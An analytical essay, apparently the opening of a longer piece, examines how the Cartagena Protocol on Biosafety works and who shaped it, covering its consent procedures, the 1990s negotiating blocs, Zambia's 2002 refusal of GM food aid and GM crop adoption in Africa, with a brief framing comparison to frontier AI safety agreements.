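# How Risk-Centered International Regimes Fare in Developing Countries, from Biosafety to AI Safety

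## What are risk-centered regimes, and how do the biosafety rules work?

A risk-centered regime is a set of international rules whose main purpose is to prevent harm from a technology or an activity. Benefits and access are secondary, if the rules cover them at all. Governments have built such regimes around ozone-depleting chemicals, nuclear material, money laundering and genetically modified organisms. Developing countries, meaning low- and middle-income states, usually join as importers and users of the technology, so they take on a duty to check, license and report on something that other countries invented and sell.

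The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety is among the clearest cases of a risk-centered regime. Governments adopted it in Montreal in January 2000 as a supplement to the Convention on Biological Diversity, the global treaty on conserving nature, and it took effect in September 2003. It controls the movement of living genetically modified organisms, including seed and grain, across borders. LegaCarta's trade treaty database entry, *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity*, describes the protocol's purpose as preventing hazards. Article 1 similarly sets the goal of "an adequate level of protection" in the Centre for International Law's unofficial copy of the text, *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (2000).

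The parent Convention has wider aims, which NEPAD, the African Union's development agency, lists in a guide to the Protocol as conserving biological diversity, using it sustainably and sharing its benefits fairly. Governments wrote a separate treaty on sharing benefits, the Nagoya Protocol, which they adopted in October 2010 and which took effect in October 2014, according to *Parties to the Nagoya Protocol* (2026). Under Nagoya, a foreign company that wants to develop a drug from a plant generally needs the consent of the country where the plant grows, and has to agree terms for sharing what it earns. Nagoya lets a government refuse because something valuable may be leaving the country, whereas Cartagena lets it refuse because something hazardous may be entering. An access regime aims instead to get a technology to people who lack it, as COVAX, the pooled scheme for buying Covid-19 vaccines,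 tried to do.

A regime's stated purpose does not guarantee results. In 2024 the Convention's members agreed on a fund to pay communities for genetic resources taken from nature, but it was nearly empty two years later, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). A risk-centered treaty can also address more than risk. In the Cartagena preamble, the parties acknowledge that biotechnology could do a great deal for human wellbeing, and Article 22 provides for training and technology transfer. But the help with biotechnology extends only as far as "it is required for biosafety", so a member country can ask for help in judging a GM crop but has no comparable claim to help in breeding one.

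### The crops and the harms

A genetically modified (GM) crop is a plant whose genetic material scientists have altered in the laboratory, often by inserting a gene from a species that could never cross with it in a field. Two traits, insect resistance and herbicide tolerance, dominate commercial planting. Insect-resistant crops, such as Bt cotton and Bt maize, usually carry a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt). The plant makes a protein that kills certain caterpillars or beetles when they feed on it, so the farmer can spray less insecticide. Herbicide-tolerant crops survive a weedkiller such as glyphosate, so the farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds. Many varieties now have both traits.

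South Africa has grown GM cotton, soybean and maize for more than two decades (Ongu, Olayide and colleagues, 2023, *Biosafety regulatory frameworks in Kenya, Nigeria, Uganda and Sweden*). Kenya approved Bt cotton for commercial growing in 2019, and Nigeria approved a cowpea that resists the pod borer, a caterpillar. Kenya and Uganda have also permitted field trials of crops that matter mostly to African farmers, including virus-resistant cassava and wilt-resistant bananas.

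The Protocol mainly addresses harm to biological diversity, but it also covers risks to human health. Pollen from a modified crop can carry the new gene into wild relatives or farmers' traditional varieties. An insecticidal protein might kill harmless species, and pests and weeds can evolve resistance. The main health worry is a new toxin or allergen in food. The treaty emphasizes centres of origin, the regions where people first domesticated a crop and where its wild relatives still grow, such as Mexico for maize. How serious these harms are depends on the plant and the place, and the drafters left that to case-by-case assessment.

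The treaty regulates what it calls living modified organisms (LMOs), which are living things with a new combination of genetic material made with modern biotechnology. "Living" means able to transfer or replicate genetic material. A genetically modified maize kernel is an LMO even if the buyer plans to eat it, because it can sprout. Flour from the same harvest cannot sprout, so it is not itself an LMO.

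### Consent before the first planting

The Protocol applies to the movement, handling and use of all LMOs that might harm biodiversity. Its strongest tool, advance informed agreement, covers much less. Under this rule, an importing country must consent before the first shipment of an LMO meant for release into its environment, such as seed for planting, live fish or microbes. The rule exempts shipments in transit and organisms bound for a laboratory or other contained facility. Human medicines fall outside the Protocol's movement rules if another international agreement or organization deals with them. The member countries, which the treaty calls Parties, can also exempt organisms that they collectively judge unlikely to do harm, though they had exempted none when NEPAD compiled its guide around 2009.

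Under Article 8, the exporting country must first notify the importing country's authority in writing, or require the exporter to do so. The notification must identify the organism and its parents, describe the inserted DNA, give the quantity and intended use, and include an existing risk assessment. It must also disclose whether the exporting country has banned or restricted the product at home.

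The importing government then has 90 days to acknowledge the file. In doing so, it says whether the file looks complete and whether it will follow its own national law, which must be consistent with the Protocol, or the default procedure in Article 10. Under the default procedure, it also tells the exporter within the same 90 days whether the seed can be shipped only with written consent or can be shipped without it after at least 90 days. If the government requires written consent, it has 270 days from receipt of the notification to respond. It can approve the shipment (with or without conditions), refuse it, ask for more information, or extend the deadline by a defined period. Days spent waiting for the exporter's information do not count toward the 270. The government must give reasons for any response other than unconditional approval.

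These deadlines are weaker than they look. Under Articles 9 and 10, a missed deadline does not count as consent, and Article 10 sets no limit on extensions. Article 12 lets an exporter request a review of a decision when circumstances or evidence change, and gives the government 90 days to reply, but it does not help an exporter still waiting for a first decision. These rules protect a country whose government employs only a few biologists, because exporters cannot gain approval for seed by waiting for an understaffed office to miss its deadline. They also allow that office to keep out a crop that farmers want without ever assessing it.

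### The lighter rule for grain

Most GM produce in world trade is grain and oilseed for mills and feedlots, and the Protocol requires far less for these shipments. NEPAD gives the usual justification, that grain not intended for planting poses minimal risk to the environment. But a kernel sold as food can still sprout, and a farmer who receives it may well sow it.

Article 11 shifts the work onto the importing government, which has to find notices of GM crop approvals and act on them under its own law. A country that approves a GM crop for its own market has 15 days to post the decision on the Biosafety Clearing-House, the treaty's online information exchange, if the crop may later be traded as food, feed or raw material. It does not have to write to each potential buyer, but it must send a paper copy to governments that have reported having no access to the site.

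A developing country with no such law can instead declare through the Clearing-House that it will decide on first imports after a risk assessment and within 270 days. If it then fails to decide, its silence implies neither consent nor refusal, which leaves both the trader and the government unsure whether the import may go ahead. The treaty text requires shipping papers to state that the cargo "may contain" LMOs and is not for planting, and to name a contact. The Parties were to settle the more detailed requirements later.

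### Judging the risk

Every decision under Article 10 must follow a risk assessment, which Article 15 requires to be scientifically sound. Under Annex III, the assessor identifies any new trait that could cause harm, estimates how likely the harm is given how much the local environment will be exposed, evaluates the consequences, and combines these into an overall estimate of risk. The assessor then recommends whether the risk is acceptable or manageable. The baseline is the unmodified parent plant in the same environment, so an assessment of Bt maize considers what the crop adds to the risks of ordinary maize grown there.

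The importing government is responsible for ensuring that the risk assessment is done, but it may require the exporter to carry it out and pay for it. This is a sensible concession to poor countries, but the fewer scientists a government has, the more its decision relies on the exporter's own dossier. Risk assessment is still an active topic among the Parties, and the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) lists it among the subjects of decisions taken in Yerevan in October 2026.

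Under the precautionary approach in Articles 10.6 and 11.8, a country may restrict an import to avoid or minimize a possible harm even without scientific certainty about the extent of that harm. LegaCarta reads this as permission to ban GM imports even where no scientific evidence of harm exists. That is a fair summary of the latitude, but it leaves out some of the conditions. A refusal of seed must still rest on a risk assessment and come with reasons, and Article 16 allows protective measures only to the extent necessary to prevent harm. Annex III adds that a lack of knowledge does not necessarily indicate a particular level of risk, or an absence of risk. The precautionary clauses also don't require refusal, so a government facing uncertainty may instead approve the import with conditions and monitor the crop.

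The preamble does not settle how the Protocol relates to trade law. It states that the Protocol does not change rights and obligations under existing agreements, but also that the Protocol is not subordinate to them. If an exporting country tried to challenge a precautionary ban under trade rules, both sides could cite the preamble.

Article 26 also lets governments weigh social and economic effects, but only those that arise from the crop's impact on biological diversity, especially the value of that diversity to indigenous and local communities. Governments must do this consistently with their other international obligations. They could clearly consider the loss of a traditional maize variety that a community depends on. It is less clear whether they could consider the risk that farmers will go into debt buying patented seed, a common objection to GM crops, because that harm does not result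 from an effect on biodiversity.

### One shipment, two countries

Suppose a company wants to send Bt maize seed for planting to two countries for the first time, from a country that is a Party to the Protocol. Both importing governments receive the notification on 1 March. One has a biosafety law and a regulator. The other has ratified the Protocol but never passed a biosafety law, and has only the national authority that Article 19 requires every Party to designate.

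| Days from receipt | Country with a biosafety law | Country without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (1 March) | Regulator receives the file | Designated authority receives the file |
| By day 90 (30 May) | Acknowledges it and directs the company to national law | Acknowledges it, chooses Article 10 and states that the seed must wait for written consent |
| By day 270 (26 November) | Assesses and decides on the timetable in national law, which must be consistent with the Protocol | Assesses, or makes the company do so and pay, then decides with reasons |
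| After a missed deadline | No consent under the Protocol | No consent under the Protocol |

The second country's decision can take longer. If its authority asks on day 150 for data from local field trials and the company takes 120 days to supply them, the deadline moves from 26 November to 26 March of the following year. The delay could be longer still, since field data on a crop can easily take a full season to collect.

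If the cargo had been maize for milling, the company would not have had to send a notification under Article 8. The first country would have applied its law. The second could have relied on the Article 11 fallback, but only if its government had made the declaration.

The duty to notify also depends on where the seed comes from. The Protocol defines "export" as movement from one Party to another, so a seller in a country outside the treaty has no such duty under Article 8. Article 24 requires only that such trade be consistent with the Protocol's objective. The first country can still demand an application under its own statute. The second has a much weaker legal basis for demanding one, and is also less able to detect the shipment.

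### Information, money and liability

The Clearing-House is meant to narrow that gap. Governments must post their biosafety laws, summaries of their risk assessments and their final decisions, so that an official in a small ministry can look up how others judged the same maize. But the entries describe risks in other countries' environments, and a reader needs some training to tell which findings apply in their own.

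The treaty is vaguest about money. Article 22 requires the Parties to cooperate in building skills and institutions in developing countries, with special attention to the least developed and to small island states. Article 28 routes the funding through the parent Convention's financial mechanism. Neither article sets an amount, and the clause on direct aid provides only that developed countries "may" give it. In a Convention on Biological Diversity decision from their tenth meeting, the Parties expressed concern that fewer of them than before had biosafety funding beyond their own budgets.

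In 2000, the negotiators could not agree on who should pay if a living modified organism causes damage, so Article 27 set a target of four years for settling the question. The Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol of 2010 requires the operator responsible for the organism to take measures to prevent or repair damage to biodiversity. It took effect only in March 2018, and 55 Parties have joined it.

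### Who joined

The Cartagena Protocol had 173 Parties in July 2026, up from 157 in October 2009, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety Ratification List* (2026). Nearly all countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America are Parties, but several of the largest exporters of GM crops are not. Argentina and Canada signed but never ratified, as did Chile, which matters more for seed than for grain. The United States and Australia did not sign, and neither did Russia, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Parties to the Cartagena Protocol and its Supplementary Protocol*. The United States cannot currently join, because only members of the parent Convention may, and it has never ratified that Convention.

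The treaty's Parties include exporters and growers of GM crops as well as importers. Brazil, one of the world's biggest GM exporters, joined in 2003, and Paraguay followed in 2004. India, China and South Africa, which all grow GM crops, are also Parties. Membership alone does not show which governments pressed for these rules and which resisted them in the negotiations of the 1990s.

The Parties review the treaty's effectiveness at least every five years. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Fifth assessment and review of the effectiveness of the Cartagena Protocol* uses indicators such as the share of Parties with laws in place, with qualified staff and with risk assessments behind their decisions. These relate to regulatory capacity, meaning the people, money, laboratories and legal authority to judge a risk and enforce a decision. A few indicators cover public consultation, which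 is only part of legitimacy, meaning that those bound by a rule accept it as rightful. None counts what farmers planted, so the review cannot show how the rules affected the adoption of genetically modified crops. A developing country could reasonably judge its membership by adoption, legitimacy and capacity, but success on one does not guarantee success on the others, since a government may build a competent regulator and still refuse every crop. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, raises the same questions because a small number of companies make it and most developing countries would enter any safety agreement as users.

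## Who shaped the biosafety rules that developing countries adopted?

Developing countries wanted a binding biosafety treaty before most wealthy states did. In the talks that produced the Convention on Biological Diversity in 1992, Malaysia and other developing countries argued that nobody should ship a modified organism into a country without that country's consent. The United States opposed the idea, and the compromise, Article 19.3, committed members only to consider a protocol. Wealthy states had more influence later, when negotiators decided what the treaty would leave out and when governments wrote the national laws to carry it out.

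### The negotiating blocs

In November 1995 the Convention's members, meeting in Jakarta, set up a working group to draft the protocol. It met six times between July 1996 and February 1999. As the talks went on, governments formed blocs that reflected their stake in GM trade more closely than the usual North-South divide.

The Miami Group consisted of the United States, Canada, Australia, Argentina, Chile and Uruguay, most of which exported GM crops or expected to. Swanby (2015), in *Who benefits from GM crops?*, says the group believed that GM crops posed no new risks and needed no special regulation, and that safety rules amounted to trade barriers. Swanby wrote for Friends of the Earth International, a network that campaigns against GM crops, so her account of her opponents' motives calls for some caution, but her list of members and outline of their demands are uncontroversial. The United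 States was not a member of the Convention and could attend the negotiations only as an observer, so it depended on the other five countries to press its case.

Nearly all other developing countries joined the Like-Minded Group, which included the African Group. Tewolde Berhan Gebre Egziabher, an Ethiopian botanist who ran his country's environmental protection agency, led both. He saw the industry as a threat to African independence, and once said of its likely hold over poor countries that there "could hardly be a more effective form of colonialism". The group's main concerns, as Swanby lists them, were more practical. Its members had little money to repair damage or police a new technology, had richer and more complicated ecosystems than the countries where companies had tested the crops, and in several cases contained centres of origin. They also feared that tropical diseases would make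 health effects harder to assess.

Some European governments were slow to support a treaty. In the mid-1990s, Britain and the Netherlands drafted voluntary guidelines, which many wealthy countries then preferred to binding rules. But the European Union came to the talks with strict approval laws and consumers who disliked GM food. By the end of the decade, it needed an international text that would not undercut its domestic restrictions, which gave it a common interest with African countries. A smaller Compromise Group, which included Japan, Mexico, Norway, South Korea and Switzerland, tried to reconcile the opposing positions.

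The talks were meant to finish in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999, but the Miami Group rejected a package that the other blocs were ready to accept. Juan Mayr, the Colombian environment minister who presided, suspended the meeting, held informal talks in Vienna that September and reconvened the negotiations in Montreal in January 2000. Governments adopted the Cartagena Protocol there before dawn on the last day.

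| Issue | Miami Group | European Union | Like-Minded Group | Result in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grain for food, feed and milling | Outside the consent procedure | Inside the treaty, with lighter rules acceptable | Same consent as for seed | Lighter rules in Article 11 |
| Precaution | In the preamble at most | In the working articles | In the working articles | Articles 10.6 and 11.8 |
| Existing trade rights | A clause protecting them | No such clause | No such clause | Two preamble statements that pull in opposite directions |
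| Social and economic effects | Leave out | Little interest | Grounds for refusing an import | Narrow version in Article 26 |
| Liability for damage | Leave out | Settle later | Rules in the treaty itself | Deferred by Article 27 |

The Miami Group protected most of its trade, which was in grain and oilseed. The European Union got the precautionary wording it needed to defend its own restrictions. The Like-Minded Group got a binding treaty, consent before the first planting and the same precautionary wording, but lost or had to dilute many of its other demands.

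Developing countries did much to set the agenda, but they could not get it adopted alone and won most where a wealthy bloc supported them. Europe backed them on precaution, and the precaution clause stayed in the treaty. Neither wealthy bloc wanted liability rules in the text or a broad right to refuse crops on economic grounds, so those demands were weakened or postponed. The Like-Minded Group also wanted to cover human medicines, but the treaty largely exempts them.

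Developing countries did not all want the same agenda. Argentina, Chile and Uruguay negotiated alongside the United States, and Mexico left the main developing-country bloc for the Compromise Group. Delegations from environment ministries dominated the talks, and agriculture ministries in the same countries might have asked for something else. The negotiating record contains little about what farmers wanted.

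### How outside influence reached national law

The Protocol depended on national laws, which most ratifying countries did not have. Governments with no experience of GM crops had to define offences, appoint a regulator and decide how strict to be. Foreign governments, companies and campaigners all tried to influence those choices.

European import rules influenced developing countries mainly by making exporters worry about losing sales. The European Union stopped approving new GM crops in late 1998 and resumed in 2004 under a stricter system. Shops must now label food when more than 0.9 percent of an ingredient comes from an approved GM crop, and traders may not sell food from an unapproved one. Many European supermarkets also removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products. An African government considering GM maize therefore had to weigh the risk that buyers might reject a whole shipment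 over traces of GM material, or lose confidence in the country's other produce.

Keeping crops separate is difficult even for a rich exporter. Godfrey (2013), in *Case Studies of African Agricultural Biotechnology Regulation*, describes how StarLink, an American maize approved only as animal feed, turned up in shipments meant for people. Godfrey attributes many developing countries' caution about genetically modified crops to trade barriers, doubts about safety, and resentment of companies that patent seed.

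The European market's influence is easiest to see in Egypt. Scientists funded by American aid had developed a potato that resists the tuber moth, which ruins potatoes in storage. Egypt sells potatoes to Europe, and Swanby reports that it stopped the research for fear of losing those buyers. South Africa also rejected the potato, but for domestic reasons. Its farmers did not consider the moth a serious problem, and its regulators found the safety data inadequate.

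Officials could copy their rules from model laws. The African Union's model law came out of the Protocol negotiations, because African officials thought the Protocol was too weak and wanted a stricter standard at home. Their draft covers products made from GM crops as well as living organisms, requires labels, and makes those who introduce a GM crop liable for harm even without proof of fault. At their July 2003 summit, African leaders urged member states to base national laws on it. A committee of the Union endorsed a revised version in May 2014, but it remains voluntary.

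Africans wrote their biosafety rules partly with foreign funding. The African Union published an account of its biosafety policy in 2011 jointly with GIZ, the German government's aid agency. The United Nations Environment Programme also helped governments draft biosafety frameworks, with money from the Global Environment Facility, which wealthy countries largely fund. The African Group had demanded strict rules years before that money arrived, so the funding probably did more to spread the position than to create it, though a sceptic could call it indirect European influence.

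The same ambiguity applies to campaign groups. Swanby worked for the African Centre for Biosafety in Johannesburg, and the Dutch foreign ministry and Brot für die Welt, a German church charity, funded her report. But her arguments also match those that African negotiators had made in the 1990s. European money gave African critics staff, travel and a louder voice than farmers' groups without foreign donors usually had, but this does not show that the donors chose the critics' opinions.

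American influence pushed the other way, toward lighter regulation. USAID, the US aid agency, launched one biotechnology program in 1991 with $13 million and later put an initial $15 million into another, which advised governments on biosafety law and trained their officials. Swanby argues that these programs steered African countries toward minimal regulation, in some cases below the Protocol's standard. She adds that when national laws moved slowly, USAID turned to regional trade blocs, whose officials care more about commerce than environment ministries do. Her reading is hostile to USAID, but it fits Washington's openly stated view that existing GM crops were safe and that heavy regulation kept them from farmers.

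US diplomats were sometimes blunter. In May 2003 the United States named Egypt as a partner in its World Trade Organization complaint about Europe's stalled approvals of GM crops. Egypt soon withdrew, and the United States put off talks on a free-trade agreement that Egypt wanted. Companies also lobbied, and at least one broke the law. In 2005 Monsanto, then the largest GM seed company, agreed to pay $1.5 million in US penalties over a $50,000 bribe to an Indonesian environment official. It had wanted Indonesia to drop a required environmental study for GM crops, but Indonesia kept the requirement.

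### Zambia refuses GM maize

Food aid brought all these pressures together in 2002. Bad weather had ruined harvests across southern Africa, and more than 12 million people in six countries needed help, close to three million of them in Zambia. The United States offered US-grown maize through the World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency. About a third of American maize was then genetically modified, and grain handlers mixed it with the rest. The kernels would arrive whole, so farmers could plant them.

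Zambia had no biosafety law to apply. President Levy Mwanawasa's government called a national consultation in Lusaka that August, where scientists, churches, farmers, politicians and aid officials argued over the offer. Most speakers opposed it. Mwanawasa then refused the maize and said hunger was no reason to feed his people "poison".

The UN's food and health agencies publicly disagreed, saying in late August that the maize was unlikely to harm human health and that people elsewhere already ate it. They also suggested milling it first so that nobody could plant it. Zimbabwe, Mozambique and Lesotho agreed to take milled maize, and Malawi and Swaziland also let GM maize in, but Zambia refused it even when milled.

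In September the government sent a team of Zambian scientists and economists to South Africa, the United States and several European countries to question regulators, researchers, companies and campaigners. According to Robert Paarlberg, an American political scientist, Greenpeace warned the team in London that organic exports to Europe would collapse. He wrote that another group there suggested that GM maize might give rise to a virus like HIV, a claim no evidence supported.

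The team advised against the maize, and the government confirmed the refusal at the end of October. The team doubted that American experience proved the maize safe for Zambians, because Americans eat little maize directly while many Zambians eat it at almost every meal. It also worried that the new genes would spread into Zambian maize, that European buyers would reject exports such as baby corn and honey, and that Zambia had no system for assessing or monitoring a GM crop.

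Some of these reasons were stronger than others. A regulator could fairly ask about the amount of maize in the Zambian diet, but that did not justify calling the grain poison. Gene flow was a real possibility if farmers planted whole kernels, but milling the grain would have prevented it and removed most of the risk to exports. Officials felt unable to approve anything because Zambia had no regulator, but it could have relied on someone else's assessment, as its neighbours in effect did.

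The World Food Programme had to remove GM maize already stored in Zambia and look for other grain, much of it in the region. The mass starvation that aid officials feared did not happen, and the 2003 harvest recovered strongly. Some families probably went hungrier for longer than necessary, though nobody has reliably measured the harm. Defenders of the refusal make the fair criticism that Washington could have given cash to buy African grain instead of shipping its own surplus, but this did not help people who were short of food that winter.

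Godfrey groups Zambia with Zimbabwe as governments that rejected the American grain, but Zimbabwe accepted milled maize. Zambia alone refused the maize in every form, although its neighbours faced the same drought, the same American offer and broadly the same European market. European pressure may have encouraged caution in all six countries, but Zambia's complete refusal must also have had domestic political causes. Plausible ones include the public consultation, influential local critics, and a new president who had won a narrow and disputed election.

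The Protocol cannot explain the refusal either, because it took effect a year later and Zambia joined only in 2004.

### Did Europe export its precaution?

Paarlberg treats Zambia as part of a larger pattern. In *Starved for Science* (2008), he argues that Africa's tight restrictions on GM crops reflect the tastes of rich Europeans more than the needs of African farmers.

1. Europe has few farmers and plenty of food, so its citizens gain little from more productive crops. They can reject GM food at almost no cost to themselves.
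2. Most Africans at the time depended on farming, and their yields were low. They therefore had much more to gain from better seed.
3. African governments acting on their own countries' interests would have been more willing to approve GM crops.
4. Europe's preferences reached them through aid, UN technical advice, campaign groups, farm trade, and the education and social ties of African elites.
5. These outside influences, more than any independent African judgment, explain why most African governments kept the crops out.

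The first premise is quite persuasive. Paarlberg points out that Europeans accept medicines made with genetic engineering, such as insulin, because the benefit to patients is obvious. Their objection to GM food therefore seems to come less from a general fear of the technology than from a reasonable unwillingness to accept even a small or uncertain risk for no visible gain.

African farmers certainly need higher yields, but the GM crops on sale in 2008 were not necessarily what they needed. Godfrey cites critics who say that companies designed those crops for large farms that buy many inputs, and few African smallholders farm that way. Some projects were developing drought-tolerant and vitamin-enriched crops to meet smallholders' needs, but most had yet to reach a market. A government could value farm science highly and still doubt that a herbicide-tolerant soybean would help a family with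 one hectare and no money for herbicide.

The third premise is about what would have happened without Europe, and the treaty talks are evidence against it. African delegates asked for tougher rules than European delegates did on liability, grain and economic effects. If they had merely absorbed European views, their demands should have roughly matched Europe's. Paarlberg could reply that environment officials negotiated the treaty, and that they were the part of African government most exposed to European ideas. That could explain the position of a few dozen delegates, but it explains less convincingly why so many parliaments and presidents later agreed with them.

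Paarlberg's own work complicates the trade channel in the fourth premise. In *Are Genetically Modified (GM) Crops a Commercial Risk for Africa?* (2006), he compared African countries' exports with the products that GM-sensitive buyers might refuse, and found that only a small share of farm exports was at risk. Europe mostly buys coffee, tea, cocoa, fruit and flowers from Africa, and most of these had no commercial GM varieties. African maize goes mainly to other African countries. Cotton lint is a fibre, so Europe's food labels do not apply to it.

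This finding leaves two possible explanations for why officials cited the risk to exports. In Paarlberg's view, campaigners and nervous buyers frightened officials into overestimating a small danger, so European influence worked through misinformation. Alternatively, officials who already disliked GM crops may have used export losses as a respectable reason for a decision they had made on other grounds. The trade figures fit both explanations, but they do show that most African governments did not have to choose between GM crops and their European customers, though Egypt's potato growers had better reason to worry.

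The fifth premise has to account for countries that took different paths under similar pressure. Aarti Gupta and Robert Falkner studied three large developing countries, Mexico, China and South Africa, in *The Influence of the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* (2006) and again in *The Limits of Regulatory Convergence* (2009). They found that the dispute between Europe and the United States was largely not pushing these countries toward one side's rules. Each government used parts of the international debate but adapted them to its own economy and politics.

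Maize originated in Mexico, which also buys huge quantities of it from the United States. Mexico restricted the planting of GM maize from 1998 but kept importing American grain, a combination that followed neither the European nor the American model. China planted GM cotton in the 1990s and spent heavily on its own research. In the early 2000s it introduced import approvals and labeling rules, which worried American soybean exporters and gave Chinese scientists time to catch up. South Africa passed a permissive law in 1997 and kept approving GM crops after it joined the Protocol, although it amended the law to fit the treaty.

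South Africa is an especially difficult case for Paarlberg because it sells a great deal of fruit and wine to Europe. If trade exposure and European ties were enough to produce a ban, South Africa should have had one. Godfrey similarly argues that South Africa, Kenya and Burkina Faso became leaders in crop biotechnology even though both the Protocol and the African Model Law encouraged precaution. Burkina Faso approved insect-resistant cotton despite being a former French colony that depended heavily on foreign aid.

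The comparisons have limits. Mexico, China and South Africa had scientists, large home markets and bargaining power that Malawi and Lesotho did not. Paarlberg's thesis is most plausible for small governments with few biologists and a donor-funded environment ministry, which may be much easier to influence. Burkina Faso's approval of GM cotton, which posed little danger to its food exports, does not show that it would have approved GM maize or cowpea as readily.

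In *Africa's Gene Revolution* (2019), the Canadian geographer Matthew Schnurr gives more weight to the decisions of African scientists, politicians and farmers, who had their own reasons to welcome or resist particular crops. Outsiders paid for much of the research and much of the opposition, but local institutions determined the outcome of both.

Uganda's experience is hard to describe as either an American or a European victory. The country had donor-backed laboratories, active campaigners on both sides and a government that spoke warmly about science. Parliament passed a biosafety bill in 2017, but President Yoweri Museveni sent it back, partly because he feared for Uganda's indigenous varieties and the communities that had bred them. Parliament passed a revised bill with strict liability rules in 2018, and Museveni rejected it in 2019. The president, the legislature and the country's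 scientists disagreed with one another, and the president had the power to block the law.

Paarlberg is right that European money and markets made caution easier and that some campaigners spread false claims, but his evidence does not show that African governments would have chosen differently without these influences. None of the comparisons here uses the strongest test, which would compare countries before and after a change in their exposure to Europe, such as a new trade agreement or the loss of a major donor, while their domestic politics stayed much the same.

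### Weaker rule-making since 2010

The Parties added binding rules after 2000, including the 2010 liability agreement that developing countries had failed to get in Montreal. Since then they have made fewer rules on biotechnology, and most of the new ones have been voluntary or vague.

In 2018 the Parties agreed on a way to choose new subjects for risk assessment guidance. The two main candidates were GM fish, which can swim across borders and breed with wild relatives, and gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population by passing to far more offspring than normal inheritance allows. In 2022 the Parties commissioned guidance for gene drive mosquitoes but not for fish. In 2024 they "welcomed" the finished text, which is voluntary, without formally adopting it, and they named no further subject.

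The Parties did even less on gene editing, which can change a plant's DNA without inserting a gene from another species. Governments disagree about whether the resulting plants are LMOs, and the consent procedure applies only if they are. Several European countries and the big GM exporters took opposing sides in 2024, and the Parties agreed only to invite governments to submit information about their national rules.

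Synthetic biology, the design or redesign of living things with engineering methods, followed a similar course under the parent Convention. In 2022 members set up a process to scan for new developments and assess them. Its experts chose five priorities, including self-spreading vaccines for wild animals. Two years later, members merely took note of this work and turned to a plan to build countries' capacity to use the technology. Some governments argued both that the subject belonged under the Protocol, which deals with risks, and that the benefits should come first.

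The process may have slowed because voluntary rules often come before binding ones. The Nagoya Protocol followed voluntary guidelines and more than a decade of talks. The process may also have slowed because other bodies took over part of the work, as the World Health Organization did with guidance on modified mosquitoes. But neither explanation accounts for governments removing steps they had recently agreed on, as they did with synthetic biology.

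Changes in the coalitions explain more. In the 1990s, most developing countries had little biotechnology industry to protect. Brazil now has one of the world's largest and has generally preferred lighter international rules. China and India have also become major biotechnology producers. The African Union has taken an interest in using gene editing to raise farm output, and some African governments see gene drives as a possible way to fight malaria. The European Union, once the richest supporter of strict rules, has been moving to exempt many gene-edited plants from its own GM law. The alliance that won the precautionary clauses has therefore weakened in both Europe and the developing world.

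Many developing countries have meanwhile put more effort into sharing the benefits of biotechnology. In 2022 they won agreement that companies should share gains from digital genetic data, and the Cali Fund followed in 2024. Even there, the wording invites governments to encourage payments but does not clearly oblige anyone to pay.

The Parties met again in Yerevan in October 2026, and the preparations suggested that little would change. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026), which reports on UN environmental talks, the August preparatory meetings dealt with a review of the Protocol and an action plan on synthetic biology. The Bulletin also reported that risk assessment had divided delegates at an earlier round.

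The Parties adopted 14 decisions in a single plenary in Yerevan on 23 October, eight of them under the Cartagena Protocol, according to EconoTimes' *COP17 Plenary Adopts 14 Decisions as Cali Fund Talks Continue* (2026). The day's decisions dealt with matters such as compliance, reporting, gender and public awareness, which keep a treaty running but do not usually add to what an importer or exporter must do. Governments also took up synthetic biology and risk assessment.

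Political attention at the Yerevan meeting was on other issues. Carbon Brief's list of key outcomes had separate headings for finance, farm and other harmful subsidies, marine life and genetic data, but none for biosafety or synthetic biology. A journalist's choice of headings is only weak evidence about legal content, but it is a fair sign of where the main fights were. The African Group, which had once fought hardest for the right to refuse GM crops, was now fighting over who should pay for genetic data. According to UN transcripts produced by speech-recognition software and cited by EconoTimes, Egypt argued for the group that companies should not decide alone whether to pay into the Cali Fund. The meeting probably kept the biosafety machinery working without reversing the move toward softer rules.

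## Did the rules slow the spread of genetically modified crops?

Approval systems delayed GM crops in many developing countries, in some for more than a decade. It is harder to establish how much of that delay the Cartagena Protocol itself caused, because almost every developing country joined it and they then made very different decisions.

At first sight, the membership figures suggest that the rules greatly slowed the spread of GM crops. According to Njagi, Muriuki and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory provisions for post-release monitoring of genetically modified organisms in Africa*, 51 of Africa's 54 countries are Parties, but only eight have commercialized a GM crop. The eight are South Africa, Nigeria (cotton, cowpea and maize), Ghana (cowpea), and five countries that started with cotton (Sudan, Malawi, Eswatini, Kenya and Ethiopia).

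ISAAA's *Africa-based Biotech and Biosafety Information Portal Launched* (2026) gives a higher count, listing ten African countries that have approved a GM crop. ISAAA is a non-profit that promotes biotech crops. Its list includes Burkina Faso, whose farmers gave up GM cotton about ten years ago. It also includes Rwanda, where officials were still waiting for permission to release a GM cassava and a GM potato, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda Nears Release of First Biotech Crops* (2026). Eight is the better figure for countries where GM seed has reached farmers and stayed in use.

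ISAAA puts Africa's GM crops at 3.98 million hectares, close to 2 percent of the world total. South Africa planted 3.5 million hectares in 2024, according to a later ISAAA summary (2026), which leaves roughly half a million for the rest of the continent. Brazil grew 70 million hectares in 2025, when the world total reached a record 216 million, according to AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*.

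The share of countries growing GM crops is only slightly lower in Africa than in the developing world as a whole. ISAAA's *Developing Nations Drive Global GM Crop Growth* (2026) counts 26 developing countries that planted them in 2024, with 57 percent of the world's GM area. About 130 Parties to the Protocol lie outside Europe, Japan, South Korea and New Zealand, and most of those are developing countries. So roughly one in five of them has planted a GM crop, against about one in six in Africa. Africa differs more in how little its growers have planted outside South Africa.

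### Why the gap does not show the cause

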